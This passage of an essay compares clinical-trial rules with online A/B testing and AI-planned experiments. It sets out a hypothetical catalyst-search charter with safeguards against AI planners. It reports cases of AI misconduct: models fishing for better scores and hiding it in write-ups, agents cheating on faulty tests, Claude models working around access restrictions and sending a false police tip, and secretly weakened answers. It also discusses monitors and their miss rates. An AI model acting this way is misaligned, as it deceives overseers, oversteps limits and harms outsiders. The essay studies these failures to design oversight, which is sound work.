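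Companies with a firm deadline can do better with the group sequential methods used in trials. *Let Them Peek* (Perini, Garrard and colleagues, 2026) presents such rules, designed for Meta, which check results daily from the fifth day and limit false positives to 10%. The rules allow for the same people returning each day, which makes each day's data less informative than data from new users. On about 2,000 online experiments, they reduced the average length from 14 days to 8. Most of the saving came from allowing experiments to stop early, rather than from the specific limits in the new rules, since O'Brien and Fleming's limits averaged 9.0 days in simulation, against 8.2 for the new rules.

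Some platforms also add and remove versions continually. In *Always-On Experimentation* (2026), Sandoval, Arbour and colleagues argue that generative AI has made new treatments so easy to produce that experimenters can no longer list them all beforehand. Their method lets people add or drop a treatment at any time, for any reason based on past data, without the master protocol of a platform trial. It limits the false discovery rate, the expected share of declared successes that are false. Limiting this rate is sensible for a company testing hundreds of advertisements, but it gives no assurance about any particular advertisement.

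### How often people stop when the result looks good

The evidence on experimenters' behaviour conflicts. Berman and colleagues followed 2,101 Optimizely experiments day by day in 2014, before the platform introduced its sequential tests, to see whether experimenters were more likely to stop just as a result crossed a threshold. *p-Hacking in A/B Testing* (2018), a later version of the study, reported that about 73% of experimenters stopped a test just when a positive effect reached 90% confidence. The earlier version put the share who stopped opportunistically at 57%, so the figure depends on the analysis.

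This behaviour raised the share of false discoveries among the affected experiments from 33% to 40%. Without it, a third of the apparent successes would still have been false, mainly because about three-quarters of the changes tested had no effect. Better stopping rules can do little to increase the share of changes that work.

*An Investigation of p-Hacking in E-Commerce A/B Testing* (Miller and Hosanagar, 2025) found essentially no opportunistic stopping in 2,270 experiments by 242 firms on another platform. Miller and Hosanagar looked for an unnatural cluster of final p-values just below the usual thresholds, and their simulations suggested that they would have detected even a modest effect. The platform did little to discourage the practice. Its dashboard moved a result from "pending" to "actionable" once it passed 95% confidence, according to an earlier version of the paper, *A meta-analytic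 investigation of p-hacking in e-commerce experimentation* (2020).

The two studies covered different customers, years and outcomes. Berman and colleagues measured clicks anywhere on the page, without knowing whether that was the experimenter's main goal, while Miller and Hosanagar used the goal each firm had chosen. Opportunistic stopping was probably common on one platform and rare on the other, and neither figure is a reliable estimate for the whole industry.

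### Rules that companies set for themselves

*Democratizing online controlled experiments at Booking.com* (Lopez Kaufman, Pitchforth and Vermeer, 2017) describes the system the travel site used to run more than a thousand experiments at once. Before starting an experiment, employees had to state which customer behaviour they wanted to change, how they expected it to change and which measures would count as evidence. A searchable registry kept every experiment, including the failures, with the final decision and the data as the experiment's owners had seen them. Two teams calculated the main figures separately, and the software hid the comparison between versions if visitors were dropping out of one at a suspicious rate.

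The registry matters because published successes can be misleading, and a company that could see only the successes would keep copying them. *Power Analysis is Essential* (Kohavi, Linowski and colleagues, 2025) examined a published claim that rounding the corners of buttons raised clicks by 55%. Much larger tests suggested little or no effect.

Companies also watch guardrail metrics, measures that an experiment must not worsen, such as sales or the number of errors. Booking.com could trace harm to a particular experiment within a minute, and any employee could stop a harmful test. The company chose not to automate this because it wanted the people responsible for a change to judge whether the change did more harm than good.

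Perini and colleagues take the opposite approach, proposing that a software agent stop the experiment, with exceptions only for data-quality checks specified in advance. They note that owners often delay acting on a stopping rule while they wait for guardrail metrics to settle. The futility limits in their design are binding, so an owner who ignores one loses the guarantee on false positives. Automatic stopping protects that guarantee, but a company would still need someone able to stop a test for harms that nobody had listed.

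### Facebook's emotional contagion study

For one week in January 2012, Facebook altered the news feeds of 689,003 users to find out whether emotions spread online. One group saw fewer of their friends' positive posts and another saw fewer negative ones. Each such post had a 10% to 90% chance of being left out whenever the feed loaded, depending on the user. People who saw fewer positive posts used about one fewer positive word per thousand words in their own posts.

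The study appeared in the journal *PNAS* in June 2014 and caused an outcry. According to Bit by Bit's *Emotional Contagion*, critics objected that users had consented only to the standard terms of service and that nobody outside had meaningfully reviewed the ethics. The researchers had written that agreeing to Facebook's data policy amounted to informed consent. But the policy did not mention research until May 2012, four months after the experiment, according to *In re*, a case file by the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), an American campaign group.

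The usual American safeguard is the Common Rule, which in most cases calls for informed consent and a chance to opt out. As a private company, Facebook did not have to follow it. Two of the researchers were at Cornell University, but its ethics board decided the project was outside its remit because Facebook had run the experiment for internal purposes. In *Editorial Expression of Concern and Correction*, the journal's editor, Verma, defended the decision to publish but worried that the data collection might not have fully respected consent and the right to opt out.

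EPIC complained to the US Federal Trade Commission, and data protection authorities in Ireland and Britain said they would look into the study. Research Live's *Facebook controversy continues with complaint to FTC* reported that Sheryl Sandberg, Facebook's chief operating officer, called the study ordinary product research and apologised only for communicating it poorly. The bioethicist Michelle Meyer and 32 colleagues argued in *Nature* that the experiment was not an egregious breach of ethics or law. They warned that punishing a company for publishing, while letting it run the same experiments for profit, would help no one.

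That October, Facebook's chief technology officer conceded that the company should have considered other methods and had more senior people review the study. *Research at Facebook* (Schroepfer, 2014) announced training, clearer guidelines and a review panel for research on sensitive subjects such as emotions. By 2016 every research proposal went first to a research lead, who could quickly approve routine tests, such as a change to a button, and sent sensitive proposals to a group of five experts. According to *Research review at Facebook* (Jackman, 2016), work on a sensitive proposal could begin only if all five agreed. Each expert therefore had a veto, but the company had designed the process and its own staff decided which proposals were sensitive.

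### LinkedIn's experiments on weak ties

Between 2015 and 2019, LinkedIn varied the contacts it suggested to more than 20 million users. It suggested more people they were loosely connected to (weak ties) to some users, and more people they were closely connected to (strong ties) to others. Karthik Rajkumar and colleagues, from LinkedIn and several universities, reported in *Science* in 2022 that moderately weak ties helped people change jobs more than strong ties did.

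After *The New York Times* covered the study, the technology ethicist Michael Zimmer objected that some users might have had better access to jobs than others. LinkedIn replied that it had followed its user agreement and privacy policy, which allowed research, and that it had not disproportionately advantaged anyone. The second claim is hard to reconcile with the study's main finding. A better defence is that nobody knew beforehand which suggestions would help, so LinkedIn did not knowingly give any group worse ones. That would justify starting the experiment, but users still had no chance to decline something that might affect their careers. LinkedIn announced no reform like Facebook's.

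### A covert test of persuasion on Reddit

From November 2024 to March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich posted more than 1,700 AI-written comments on r/changemyview, a Reddit forum where people invite others to challenge their opinions. They wanted to know whether AI could change people's minds. Some comments were written under false identities, including those of a rape survivor and a trauma counsellor. Others used another AI model's guesses about a person's age, sex and politics, based on their past posts.

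A university ethics committee did review this study. It called the project exceptionally challenging and advised the researchers to inform participants as far as possible and follow the platform's rules, but its advice was not binding. The forum prohibited undisclosed AI comments. Its moderators said the researchers had switched from arguments based on general values to personalised ones without going back to the committee. In a drug trial, a change like that would normally need an approved amendment.

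The moderators learned of the experiment only after it had ended and complained to the university. The researchers replied that they had checked every comment for harm before posting it, and that the subject was important enough to justify breaking the forum's rule. Reddit's chief legal officer called the experiment deeply wrong, morally and legally. The company banned the accounts and threatened legal action. The university formally warned the lead researcher and promised stricter review, and the researchers decided not to publish their results.

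### What the companies reproduced and what they left out

| Function of outside approval | Online counterpart | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Rules set in advance | Booking.com's pre-registration | An outsider who holds a copy |
| Control of false positives | Always-valid and group sequential tests | A common limit that companies must meet |
| Ethics review | Facebook's group of five | Reviewers whom the company does not choose |
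| Consent | Terms of service | A chance to refuse a particular experiment |
| Publication of failures | Internal registries | Access for anyone outside the company |
| Power to stop | Any employee, at Booking.com | Someone independent of the company |

Companies have been better at controlling errors that cost them money than harms to their users. A false positive leads a company to adopt a useless feature, so companies have a reason to pay for better statistics. They have much less reason to ask for consent that users might refuse, or to publish failures that competitors could learn from. The reaction to Facebook's study may have led other companies to keep quiet about their experiments.

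Requiring outside approval for every test of a button colour would be unreasonable when one company runs a thousand tests at a time. Approval is easier to justify for experiments on people's moods, job prospects or political opinions, where ending the test may not reverse the harm. The Zurich case suggests that an outside reviewer would need the authority to refuse a study and would need to be told about changes while it is running.

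## Applying fixed adaptive rules to experiments planned by AI

Online companies let software divide visitors between versions, but people usually decide which versions to test. In an AI-planned campaign, software makes that decision too.

### How AI chooses the next experiment

Automated laboratories, where robots mix and test samples, often use Bayesian optimisation. A statistical model fitted to the results so far predicts how well each untried recipe will do and estimates how uncertain that prediction is. A formula then ranks the recipes. One common formula, expected improvement, averages the amount by which a recipe might beat the best result so far, counting anything worse as zero.

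Suppose the best recipe so far yields 60%. The model predicts 62% for recipe A, with a standard deviation of 2 points, and 57% for recipe B, with a standard deviation of 10. The expected improvement is 2.2 points for A and 2.7 for B, so the robot makes B next. The formula accounts only for the next experiment, but reviewers can read it and run it in simulation, as they can with a trial's allocation rules.

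A language-model agent has no such formula. It reads the results and describes the next experiment in words, so it can propose one that nobody listed beforehand. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured how well such models choose experiments on eight AI research problems, such as selecting training data for a language model. The model under test proposed each experiment, and a separate AI agent, the same in every run, wrote the code and reported the results. Each run could use up to 40 hours on one AI chip.

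Jaffe and Sherburn compared 20 models with 24 human experts, with at least two experts per problem, and used the best human attempt at each problem as the standard. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, was 2.3 times as efficient (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37), meaning roughly that it reached the same score in less than half the computing time. Its runs cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for the experts.

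Several of the controls resembled those of a trial. The budget was fixed, and the planning model never received the scores that decided its final result. One AI monitor checked each proposal before the coding agent received it, and another checked each report on its way back. After every run, an AI auditor searched the full record for cheating, and people confirmed each case it flagged. The auditor flagged none of the final submissions from the newest models. Jaffe and Sherburn attribute this partly to careful instructions and task design.

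The models were worse than the experts at telling a real improvement from chance. In the strongest human attempts, the experts first measured how much the score varied between identical runs, and later ignored any single gain smaller than this variation. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment with a new random seed.

One version of Opus 5.0, which had to keep thinking while its experiments ran, often wrote down numerical predictions and conditions for abandoning an experiment before seeing the results. It was an estimated 1.38 times as efficient as the ordinary version, but the confidence interval ran from 0.86 to 2.18. It also searched the literature more widely, so any gain may have had nothing to do with the predictions.

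All eight problems came with a quick and reliable score. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four of them, the two models they tested became about half as efficient, but four problems are too few to rule out chance.

### When the planner also writes the report

The research group Epoch AI gave its agents the more open-ended task of inventing a new way to train a language model (Owen and Bye, 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each had 3,000 hours of chip time and no internet access. Epoch AI compared their methods with one that human researchers had recently published and neither model had seen. Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain, after an adjustment for how much its method slowed training, and Fable 5 achieved no real improvement.

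The Epoch AI researchers checked the submissions against the records of the runs and found that both models had reported inflated results. The models had repeated nearly identical training runs until random variation produced a better score, and the records show that both recognised this would mislead. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", but its write-up mentioned them only in passing, and Sol's left them out. Both write-ups also made the methods sound more original than they were.

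This is another form of the problem of repeated looks. If a method does nothing and its score varies between runs with a standard deviation of one point, the best of ten runs will be about 1.5 points above the average. A reader can correct for that only if they know there were ten runs.

Outside experts can also judge the finished work. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* discusses two case studies in which agents had six days and thousands of dollars of computing to answer the central question of an unpublished paper. The agents did all the engineering without help, and the researchers who wrote the original papers graded the results. The paper concludes that agents can't yet do this kind of research.

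Models also seem weaker at deciding what is worth studying. *IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compared more than 90,000 proposals, which six models wrote from literature available in 2025, with what researchers published in 2026. The proposals matched the broad directions but often missed the concrete approaches. Disagreeing with human researchers is not always a mistake, and researchers also disagree with one another. Anthropic built a test from 92 pairs of AI safety research proposals and estimated that human researchers agreed with the test's answers 77% of the time. Even so, the gap Zhong and colleagues found is a reason for people to keep choosing the aim of a campaign. In Jaffe and Sherburn's work, too, a person had set the problem before the efficiency they measured began.

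### A system that predicts and advises

In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) propose a "Scientist AI" that would have no goals to pursue in the world. One part would generate theories that explain the data, and another would answer questions by estimating probabilities. They argue that such a system could help to design experiments without acting as an agent. Scientist AI is so far only a research plan.

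An AI system's predictions can help people choose between experiments. Suppose a catalyst stops working, either because sulphur has poisoned it or because its particles have clumped together, and the two explanations seem equally likely. Heating a fresh sample without sulphur has a 10% chance of ruining it if sulphur was the cause and a 90% chance if clumping was. A different experiment has a 50% chance of failure under one explanation and 60% under the other. The heating experiment is expected to provide about 0.53 bits of information about which explanation is right, and the other less than 0.01. The system only has to supply the probabilities, and a person can decide whether to run the test.

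This arrangement resembles that of an IDMC, which makes recommendations while the sponsor decides. The protection depends on people considering the advice, because if a laboratory automatically runs every experiment the system ranks first, the system is planning the campaign.

Bengio and colleagues also suggest using a Scientist AI as a guardrail for ordinary agents. It would estimate the probability that a proposed action causes harm and block the action if that probability was too high. This would provide outside oversight, but because it would evaluate one action at a time, it would not reveal that an agent had run the same harmless experiment ten times and reported only the best result.

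### Approving a learned system's changes in advance

Makers of medical devices can already get advance approval for changes to a learned system. They often want to retrain an AI device on new data, but a significant change normally requires a new application to the FDA. Since 2022, Congress has let makers submit a predetermined change control plan with their application, as the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* explains. If the FDA authorises the plan, changes that follow it need no further application. The agency published final guidance for AI devices in December 2024 and again in August 2025, when Brown and Szewczyk (2025) summarised it in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*.

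A plan has three parts, according to the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024). The description of modifications lists each planned change, how often it may happen, and whether people or software will make it. The modification protocol explains how the maker will collect data, retrain the system, test it against criteria set in advance, and release the update. The impact assessment covers the benefits and risks of the changes and how the maker will reduce the risks. The FDA recommends including only a limited number of specific changes that the maker can test.

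The guidance gives hypothetical examples of changes that fall inside and outside a plan:

| Authorised device | Inside the plan | Outside the plan |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital monitor that detects when a patient becomes unstable | Retraining to reduce false alarms, with sensitivity kept within a set margin of the original device's | Claiming to predict instability before it starts |
| Software that helps primary care staff assess skin lesions | Use on more smartphones whose cameras meet a set standard | Use with heat-sensing cameras, or by patients themselves |

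In the monitor example, the maker retrains the system as planned and discovers by accident that it can now predict instability. The maker must submit a new application before advertising this ability, because the plan included no method for testing it. More generally, planned changes must keep the device within its intended use.

The margin in that example is measured against the original device. If each update could be 2 points less sensitive than the version before it, five updates could lower the monitor's sensitivity by 10 points without any of them failing its test. The FDA therefore recommends comparing each new version with both the original and the latest one.

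The FDA also wants makers to keep test data away from the people developing the system, and asks how they will prevent bias if they reuse the data. Even with fresh data for each test, the more useless updates a maker tests, the more likely it is that one will pass by luck.

These plans are more binding than most adaptation rules in trials. A maker may skip a planned change, but if it makes the change without following the plan, the device generally becomes "adulterated and misbranded" under the law, and the FDA may seek to seize it or obtain an injunction. Changing the plan usually requires another application. The agency will consider plans for automatic updates and suggests that makers limit how far these updates can go.

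### A charter for a catalyst search

Similar rules could govern chemistry experiments planned by AI. The charter below is hypothetical, and its numbers are illustrative. Many of its items have precedents in clinical trials or device plans, but applying them to a catalyst search is an extrapolation.

A laboratory wants a better catalyst for turning carbon dioxide and hydrogen into methanol. Its current catalyst yields 12%, with a standard deviation of 1 percentage point between batches, and the laboratory hopes to reach 14%. A language-model agent will choose the recipes, and robots will make and test 20 samples a day.

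| Item | Entry in the charter | Clinical source? |
|---|---|---|
| Permitted experiments | Mixtures of eight listed metals, at up to 280 °C and 60 bar | Yes: the treatments and doses in a protocol |
| Objective | Methanol yield after 24 hours, by a fixed method of measurement | Yes: the main outcome |
| Horizon | The quality of the recipes chosen at the end of this campaign | New: adapted from the patient horizon |
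| Budget | 400 exploratory tests, including 40 of the present catalyst, then 32 confirmatory tests | Yes: maximum size and a control arm |
| Review points | After 100, 200 and 300 tests | Yes: interim analyses |
| Stopping rules for results | Go to confirmation early if a recipe has a 90% probability of exceeding 14%; consider stopping if the chance of finding one falls below 10% | Yes: graduation in I-SPY 2 and futility rules |
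| Emergency stop | Robots shut down at once after a leak or overheating | New: taken from industrial safety |
| Frozen planner | Fixed model version, instructions, tools and settings; no internet access | New for language models; device plans offer a precedent for updates |
| Simulation report | 250 virtual campaigns in each of four scenarios | Yes: the report filed for an adaptive trial |
| Independent analyst | Conducts the reviews and the final test | Yes: the IDMC and its statisticians |
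| Access log | Who saw which results, and every experiment the planner requested, repeated or cancelled | Yes for people; new for the planner |
| Departures | Reviewers may override the rules for exploration, with written reasons; the final test is binding | Yes: binding and non-binding rules |

The charter separates exploration from confirmation, as drug developers do. The planner has a lot of freedom during exploration, so its best result is poor evidence that a recipe beats the present catalyst. If all 360 new recipes were no better than that catalyst, chance alone would still make one appear to yield about 15%.

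The planner therefore selects three finalists, and the laboratory makes eight fresh batches of each, plus eight of the current catalyst. The analyst labels the samples with codes and randomises the order of testing. Each finalist must beat the current catalyst in a test with a type I error rate of 0.83%, a third of the usual 2.5%. A finalist with a true yield of 14% has about a 90% chance of passing.

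If all three finalists are useless, the chance that any of them passes is at most 2.5%, whatever method the planner used to choose them. The laboratory can promise this without understanding how the language model works, because the final test uses only batches made after the choice. The promise fails if the planner can affect the final measurements, or if the laboratory runs the search many times and reports only a success. Ten such searches in which no candidate works would have the same 22% risk of at least one false discovery as a platform trial of ten useless drugs. The laboratory should therefore register every campaign with an outsider before it starts, and report them all.

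The planning horizon is simpler than in a trial. A failed recipe harms no patient, so the planner does not have to weigh the samples it is testing against people who will benefit later. It can test an unpromising recipe purely to learn from it, provided this improves the final choice. The horizon also ends with the campaign, so the planner has no need to acquire equipment or influence for future searches. Bengio and colleagues mention short planning horizons as one way to limit an agent's ability to form dangerous plans.

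Two of each day's 20 samples are the current catalyst, because equipment can drift, just as patients and care can change during a trial. This gives ten such tests between reviews. If their average shifts by 1 point from one review to the next, the change is just over twice its standard error, which is enough reason to check the equipment.

A statistical model specified in the charter, not the planner, calculates the probabilities at each review, because the planner should not decide whether its own search is going well. The Epoch AI results are a good reason for this and for letting the analyst write the final report from the complete log.

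### Freezing, testing and replacing the planner

Freezing a language model means recording its name and fixing its instructions, the tools it can use and the settings that control how randomly it picks words, because all of these affect its choices. A frozen model may still choose different experiments after the same results, but the odds of each choice stay the same. Internet access would make those odds shift during the campaign, because web pages change.

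The simulation report should cover four scenarios: no better catalyst exists, several better ones exist, the equipment drifts, and a faulty sensor makes some bad recipes look excellent. The last scenario tests whether the planner detects a suspicious result or keeps exploiting it.

Simulating a language model is expensive. In TasteVal, the $282 average for Opus 5.5 included up to $100 of chip time for the experiments, which leaves about $180 for the AI models. At that price, the charter's 1,000 virtual campaigns would cost $180,000, and the 100,000 repetitions that ICH suggests for estimating a type I error rate would cost $18 million for a single scenario. The laboratory doesn't need those 100,000 repetitions, because ordinary statistics already limit the confirmatory test's error rate. It only needs simulations to estimate how often the search succeeds, and 250 campaigns are enough to estimate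 an 80% success rate to within about 5 percentage points.

The company that supplies the model might withdraw it during the search. The charter could allow a replacement in advance, as a device plan does. The new version would have to go through the same simulations, and its success rate could be no more than 10 percentage points below the original's. With 250 campaigns for each version, the laboratory would have about an 80% chance of confirming this if the two were equally good. It would switch only at a review point and would always compare each new version with the original. Any other change of model would count as a departure.

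### Handling departures

Suppose the planner requests a ninth metal on the eighth day. The robots' software rejects the request because the metal is not on the list, and forwards it to the laboratory's staff. They may approve the metal after a safety check, but must record the reason before the next batch. If they do approve it, the simulated success rate no longer describes the campaign, but the limit on false discoveries still holds because the final test has not changed.

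The rules allow a planner to repeat a promising recipe six times, and the repeats may be useful. The log contains all six results, and the analyst uses their average. If the planner changes the program that calculates the yield, the analyst halts the campaign, restores the program and recalculates every result from the raw measurements. Results that nobody can recalculate do not count towards the choice of finalists.

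The staff have no such discretion in the final test. If a finalist narrowly misses the limit, they cannot add more batches and test again. They can start a new confirmatory test with fresh batches, but they have to register it and report the first result alongside the new one.

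## Where the comparison with clinical trials fails

The catalyst charter suits an unusually simple campaign, with eight permitted metals and a single number to improve. Other AI-planned campaigns differ from drug trials in ways that could make the borrowed rules useless or lead people to trust them too much.

### Hypotheses invented along the way

A confirmatory trial tests a few named treatments against one main outcome. A language-model agent may start with a vague aim and think of its hypotheses as it works, so nobody can list them in a protocol.

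Drug developers face a milder version of this problem in exploratory trials, where the FDA draft accepts general principles because separate trials usually follow. The same latitude is fair for a research campaign only if someone also funds experiments to confirm its results.

In *Inference After Coding Agents*, Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich (2026) gave AI agents simulated data with no real effects and asked for one compelling, defensible finding. Claude Opus 5.5 reported a statistically significant result 54% of the time and OpenAI's GPT-6.1-Sol did so 88% of the time, compared with 5% for a single test chosen in advance. Some agents tried to correct for the number of analyses they had run, but this did not solve the problem because the set of analyses they corrected for also depended on the data.

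As a remedy, *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) recommends making AI systems register every hypothesis in a public, machine-readable repository before any simulation or automated laboratory test. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) argues, against sceptics, that registration is more necessary when an experiment costs a dollar and takes 30 seconds, because researchers can keep trying settings until one works and readers never see the others. Researchers could still explore freely if they labelled the work as exploration.

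Registration can't make a long list of guesses reliable, however. Suppose an agent registers 1,000 hypotheses, of which 10 are true, and tests each with 80% power and a 2.5% type I error rate. It will find about 8 true effects and 25 false ones, so about three-quarters of its discoveries will be wrong. If half the hypotheses were true, only about 3% of its discoveries would be wrong. The 2.5% limit works well for drugs partly because earlier trials have removed many poor candidates. If the agent retests its 33 discoveries on fresh data, about six true effects will pass, along with an average of less than one false effect.

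When there are no fresh data, researchers can reset an agent and run it again, which they can't do with a human analyst. Gunsilius and colleagues rerun the agent on random parts of the data to see whether it favours its chosen analysis when the result looks good. Suppose it chooses that analysis in 30% of all reruns, but in 60% of those where the p-value is at least as small as the original. The reported p-value is then multiplied by the ratio of the two rates, which is 2, so 0.03 becomes 0.06. In simulations, this correction brought the false positive rate close to 5%.

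The method works only if the agent's tendencies are stable and nobody revised its instructions after seeing the data. It also requires data that already exist, because a planner that chooses laboratory experiments might choose different ones on each rerun, and their results would not be available.

### Planners that can gain from a loophole

Unlike a randomisation formula, an AI planner pursues an objective, and it may satisfy the wording of that objective without doing what people wanted. It may also report selectively, as both models did in Epoch AI's test.

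The planner's role is closer to that of a trial's sponsor, though, and trials already keep interim results from sponsors with money at stake. The same separation is therefore worth copying when a planner has something to gain. It will protect the results only if the planner stays within its limits, and recent evidence on whether planners do so is mixed.

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes Claude models getting around access restrictions on real systems and submitting a sensitive form on a real website. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports the company's explanation that, in most cases, Claude could not complete a task and "works around a restriction instead of stopping". Anthropic judged the real-world impact to be minimal. As Rijo (2026) points out in *Anthropic cuts web access in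 all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds*, it did not say what share of runs contained such actions. Without that figure, readers cannot use the report to estimate how often a planner would break its rules.

In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) measured cheating rates in 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents. Each agent got a programming problem with a faulty test that no correct program could pass. The instructions forbade tricks to get past the test and told agents to stop and explain if they could not complete the task. With the model Vaid used most, 7% of agents working alone cheated, compared with 94% of agents in teams that shared their work, after they had seen a teammate's cheat marked as accepted.

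Lone agents also cheated much more often when they read one sentence saying that code passing the visible tests would be accepted (30 of 68 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 without it). This result supports hiding the final test from the planner, as Jaffe and Sherburn did.

Models also differed greatly. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see a teammate's accepted cheat. A laboratory therefore has to test the planner it intends to use in the setting where that planner will work. Vaid's percentages may not apply to a chemistry laboratory, because all the tasks were programming problems and the experimenter planted the first cheat in most experiments.

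Independent review helped less than one would expect from clinical trials. An AI reviewer approved only one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who then saw the cheats copied them anyway. This is a reason to keep rejected work out of the records that agents share in a campaign, much as trials keep interim results from investigators, although Vaid did not test this. Warnings from honest agents worked well if they came early. With one cheater in view and no acceptance label, 61 of 80 agents cheated without a warning, 12 after one warning and 2 after two. In another experiment, 82% still cheated after a warning if the system had already accepted the cheat.

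A sponsor that breaks the rules can lose an approval worth billions, but an AI planner has no comparable reason to be careful. Software should therefore enforce the most important limits. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a monitor that blocks a model's attempt to escape its test environment before the action runs, ends the task and alerts a person. The catalyst laboratory's robots use a simpler check, rejecting any metal that is not on the list.

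Selective reporting is harder to block because it can look like ordinary editing. In *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025) examined two earlier systems that automate research and found that both favoured experiments with good scores on the final test data, even when other results were weak. An AI auditor that read only the finished papers was 51% accurate at judging whether they had such flaws, little better than chance if half of them did. When it also had the logs and code, it was 74% accurate. The access log in the charter is therefore worth requiring, but an audit that is wrong about a quarter of the time can't replace a confirmatory test.

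### Who can say no

A drug company that ignores the regulator may be unable to sell its drug, so it has a reason to follow the rules years before it applies for approval. Most laboratory and computer experiments need no such approval, so a laboratory could adopt a charter and drop it as soon as it became inconvenient.

Several other organisations can refuse something that a campaign needs:

| Gatekeeper | What it can refuse | What it misses |
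|---|---|---|
| Funder | Money for a campaign without agreed rules | Work that a company pays for itself |
| Biosafety committee | Work with dangerous microbes or some kinds of genetic engineering | Most chemistry and computer experiments |
| Equipment or materials provider | Robot time, or an order for a suspicious DNA sequence | Laboratories that own the equipment or find another supplier |
| AI provider | Hazardous requests to its model | Models that people run on their own computers |
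| Journal | Papers without complete logs and code | Unpublished work, and any harm already done |

Biosafety committees are the closest equivalent to a trial's ethics committee, because they review a plan beforehand and can withhold approval. But they look mainly for physical danger and may not assess whether the experiment can answer its question. This matters because *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) reports that studies by AI agents often have too little data or rely on a single random seed. A regulator reviewing a trial design would probably object to both. Luo and colleagues want journals to require logs and code, which would give researchers a reason to keep honest records from the start.

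An AI provider can intervene while a campaign is running. Fortune (2026) reported that Claude Fable 5 openly redirected restricted biology and cybersecurity requests to a less powerful model. At launch, it also gave deliberately weakened answers to some requests about AI development, without telling the user. The laboratory can log an open refusal as a departure from the plan. Secret weakening would ruin the experiment, because the laboratory could not tell whether a poor result came from the idea or from the weakened answers.

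Governments can also cut off access to the AI models. Axios' *They screwed us* (2026) recounts how a dispute with the US administration took Anthropic's models offline in June 2026. Such a shutdown interrupts harmless and dangerous experiments alike, since nobody has reviewed either. Developers sometimes pause their own work, as Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) describes, but they can then resume when they like.

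These substitutes work best in combination. A university laboratory that needs a grant, a DNA order and a published paper has to satisfy at least three of them. A private company running software experiments on its own computers, with its own AI model, may not have to satisfy any, and this kind of campaign can also run fastest.

### When a true result is the danger

Trial rules protect the people who enrol and the patients who will later rely on the result. In some experimental campaigns, however, the main hazard is the knowledge or material they produce. Suppose an AI system looks for a new pesticide and finds a compound that is extremely poisonous to people. A stricter limit on type I error would only make that finding more reliable, and so more useful to someone who wanted to poison people.

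A clinical trial has a list of participants and their consent forms, but a campaign can also affect people who never agreed to take part. In the case that Fortune reported, Anthropic had asked Claude Haiku 4.5 to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. On 18 July the model sent a false tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police website. The tip went to spam and never reached detectives, and the police did not learn of it until Anthropic told them in October. The test had no participant list or consent forms that covered the police or the victim's family.

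Clinical trials offer a partial answer, because an ethics committee weighs the risks before anyone enrols. Reviewers of a hazardous series of experiments could likewise ask what success would produce and who might misuse it. They could then narrow the search, require the laboratory to account for every sample, and decide beforehand who may read the results.

Those precautions conflict with another lesson from trials, to register experiments and publish the failures. Some trials keep their adaptation rules in restricted documents, and a similar compromise could have an outside body hold the campaign's plan and log without publishing them. But a trial's results normally become public eventually. If a dangerous result has to stay secret permanently, other scientists can't check it, and the public has to trust the few people with access to it.

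### Thousands of choices a day

A monitoring committee may meet every few months, but an AI system can make thousands of choices in a day, too many for any committee to approve one by one.

In a clinical trial, a computer assigns each patient to a treatment by a rule the trial's committee has already accepted, so the committee doesn't approve individual assignments. ICH also wants randomisation systems to have algorithms built in for foreseeable changes, such as dropping an arm. This works because planners can foresee nearly everything the system might do. A language model can propose something nobody foresaw, so another program has to check its actions as they happen.

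There is already far more material than people can read. For *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), Anthropic scanned about 481 million records of its models' work, and Claude reviewed the 9.2 million that looked relevant. At ten minutes per record, one person would need about 850 working years to review that many. An earlier, narrower search had missed some records, including those of a January incident. Staff found the gap in August while gathering material for METR, an outside evaluation group, so the planned outside review was useful before it began.

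Automatic checks also make mistakes. Suppose a planner takes 5,000 actions a day and one in 1,000 breaks a rule. A monitor that catches 99% of violations and wrongly flags 1% of permitted actions will send people about 55 alerts a day, of which about 50 are false alarms. Over three months it will miss four or five violations. Those misses may be acceptable if the laboratory can undo the damage, but a person should approve any action it can't undo, such as releasing a substance or contacting someone outside.

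A campaign also has an advantage over a trial because it can usually stop and wait. A software experiment can pause overnight with little loss, whereas doctors in the aducanumab trials had to keep treating patients during the interim analysis. Planners can schedule reviews by the number of experiments instead of by date, as the catalyst charter does. A faster campaign would then reach its reviews sooner and have to wait for the reviewers.

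### Which campaigns resemble trials

| Campaign | Comparison with a trial | What carries over | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI sets the doses or odds in a drug trial | Close | Nearly all the rules, and the regulator | Experience with learned policies |
| Robots search a fixed list of safe recipes | Close | Free exploration, then a binding test on fresh samples | An outside body that can refuse |
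| An agent looks for patterns in existing data | Partial | Registration and limits on error | Fresh data, unless someone held some back |
| Agents try to improve software or AI models | Partial | Hidden final tests, logs and fixed budgets | Time for human review, and a licensing gate |
| AI tests messages on the public | Partial | Stopping rules and ethics review | Consent, and a reviewer with the power to refuse |
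| AI searches for dangerous organisms or weaknesses in computer systems | Misleading | Prior review and emergency stops | Any protection from a correct but dangerous result |

A campaign can move from one row to another while it is running. If the catalyst laboratory let its planner design new molecules, some of them might be poisonous, and reviewers could not judge that risk from the approval for mixtures of eight metals. The laboratory would need a new hazard review before it made any of the molecules.
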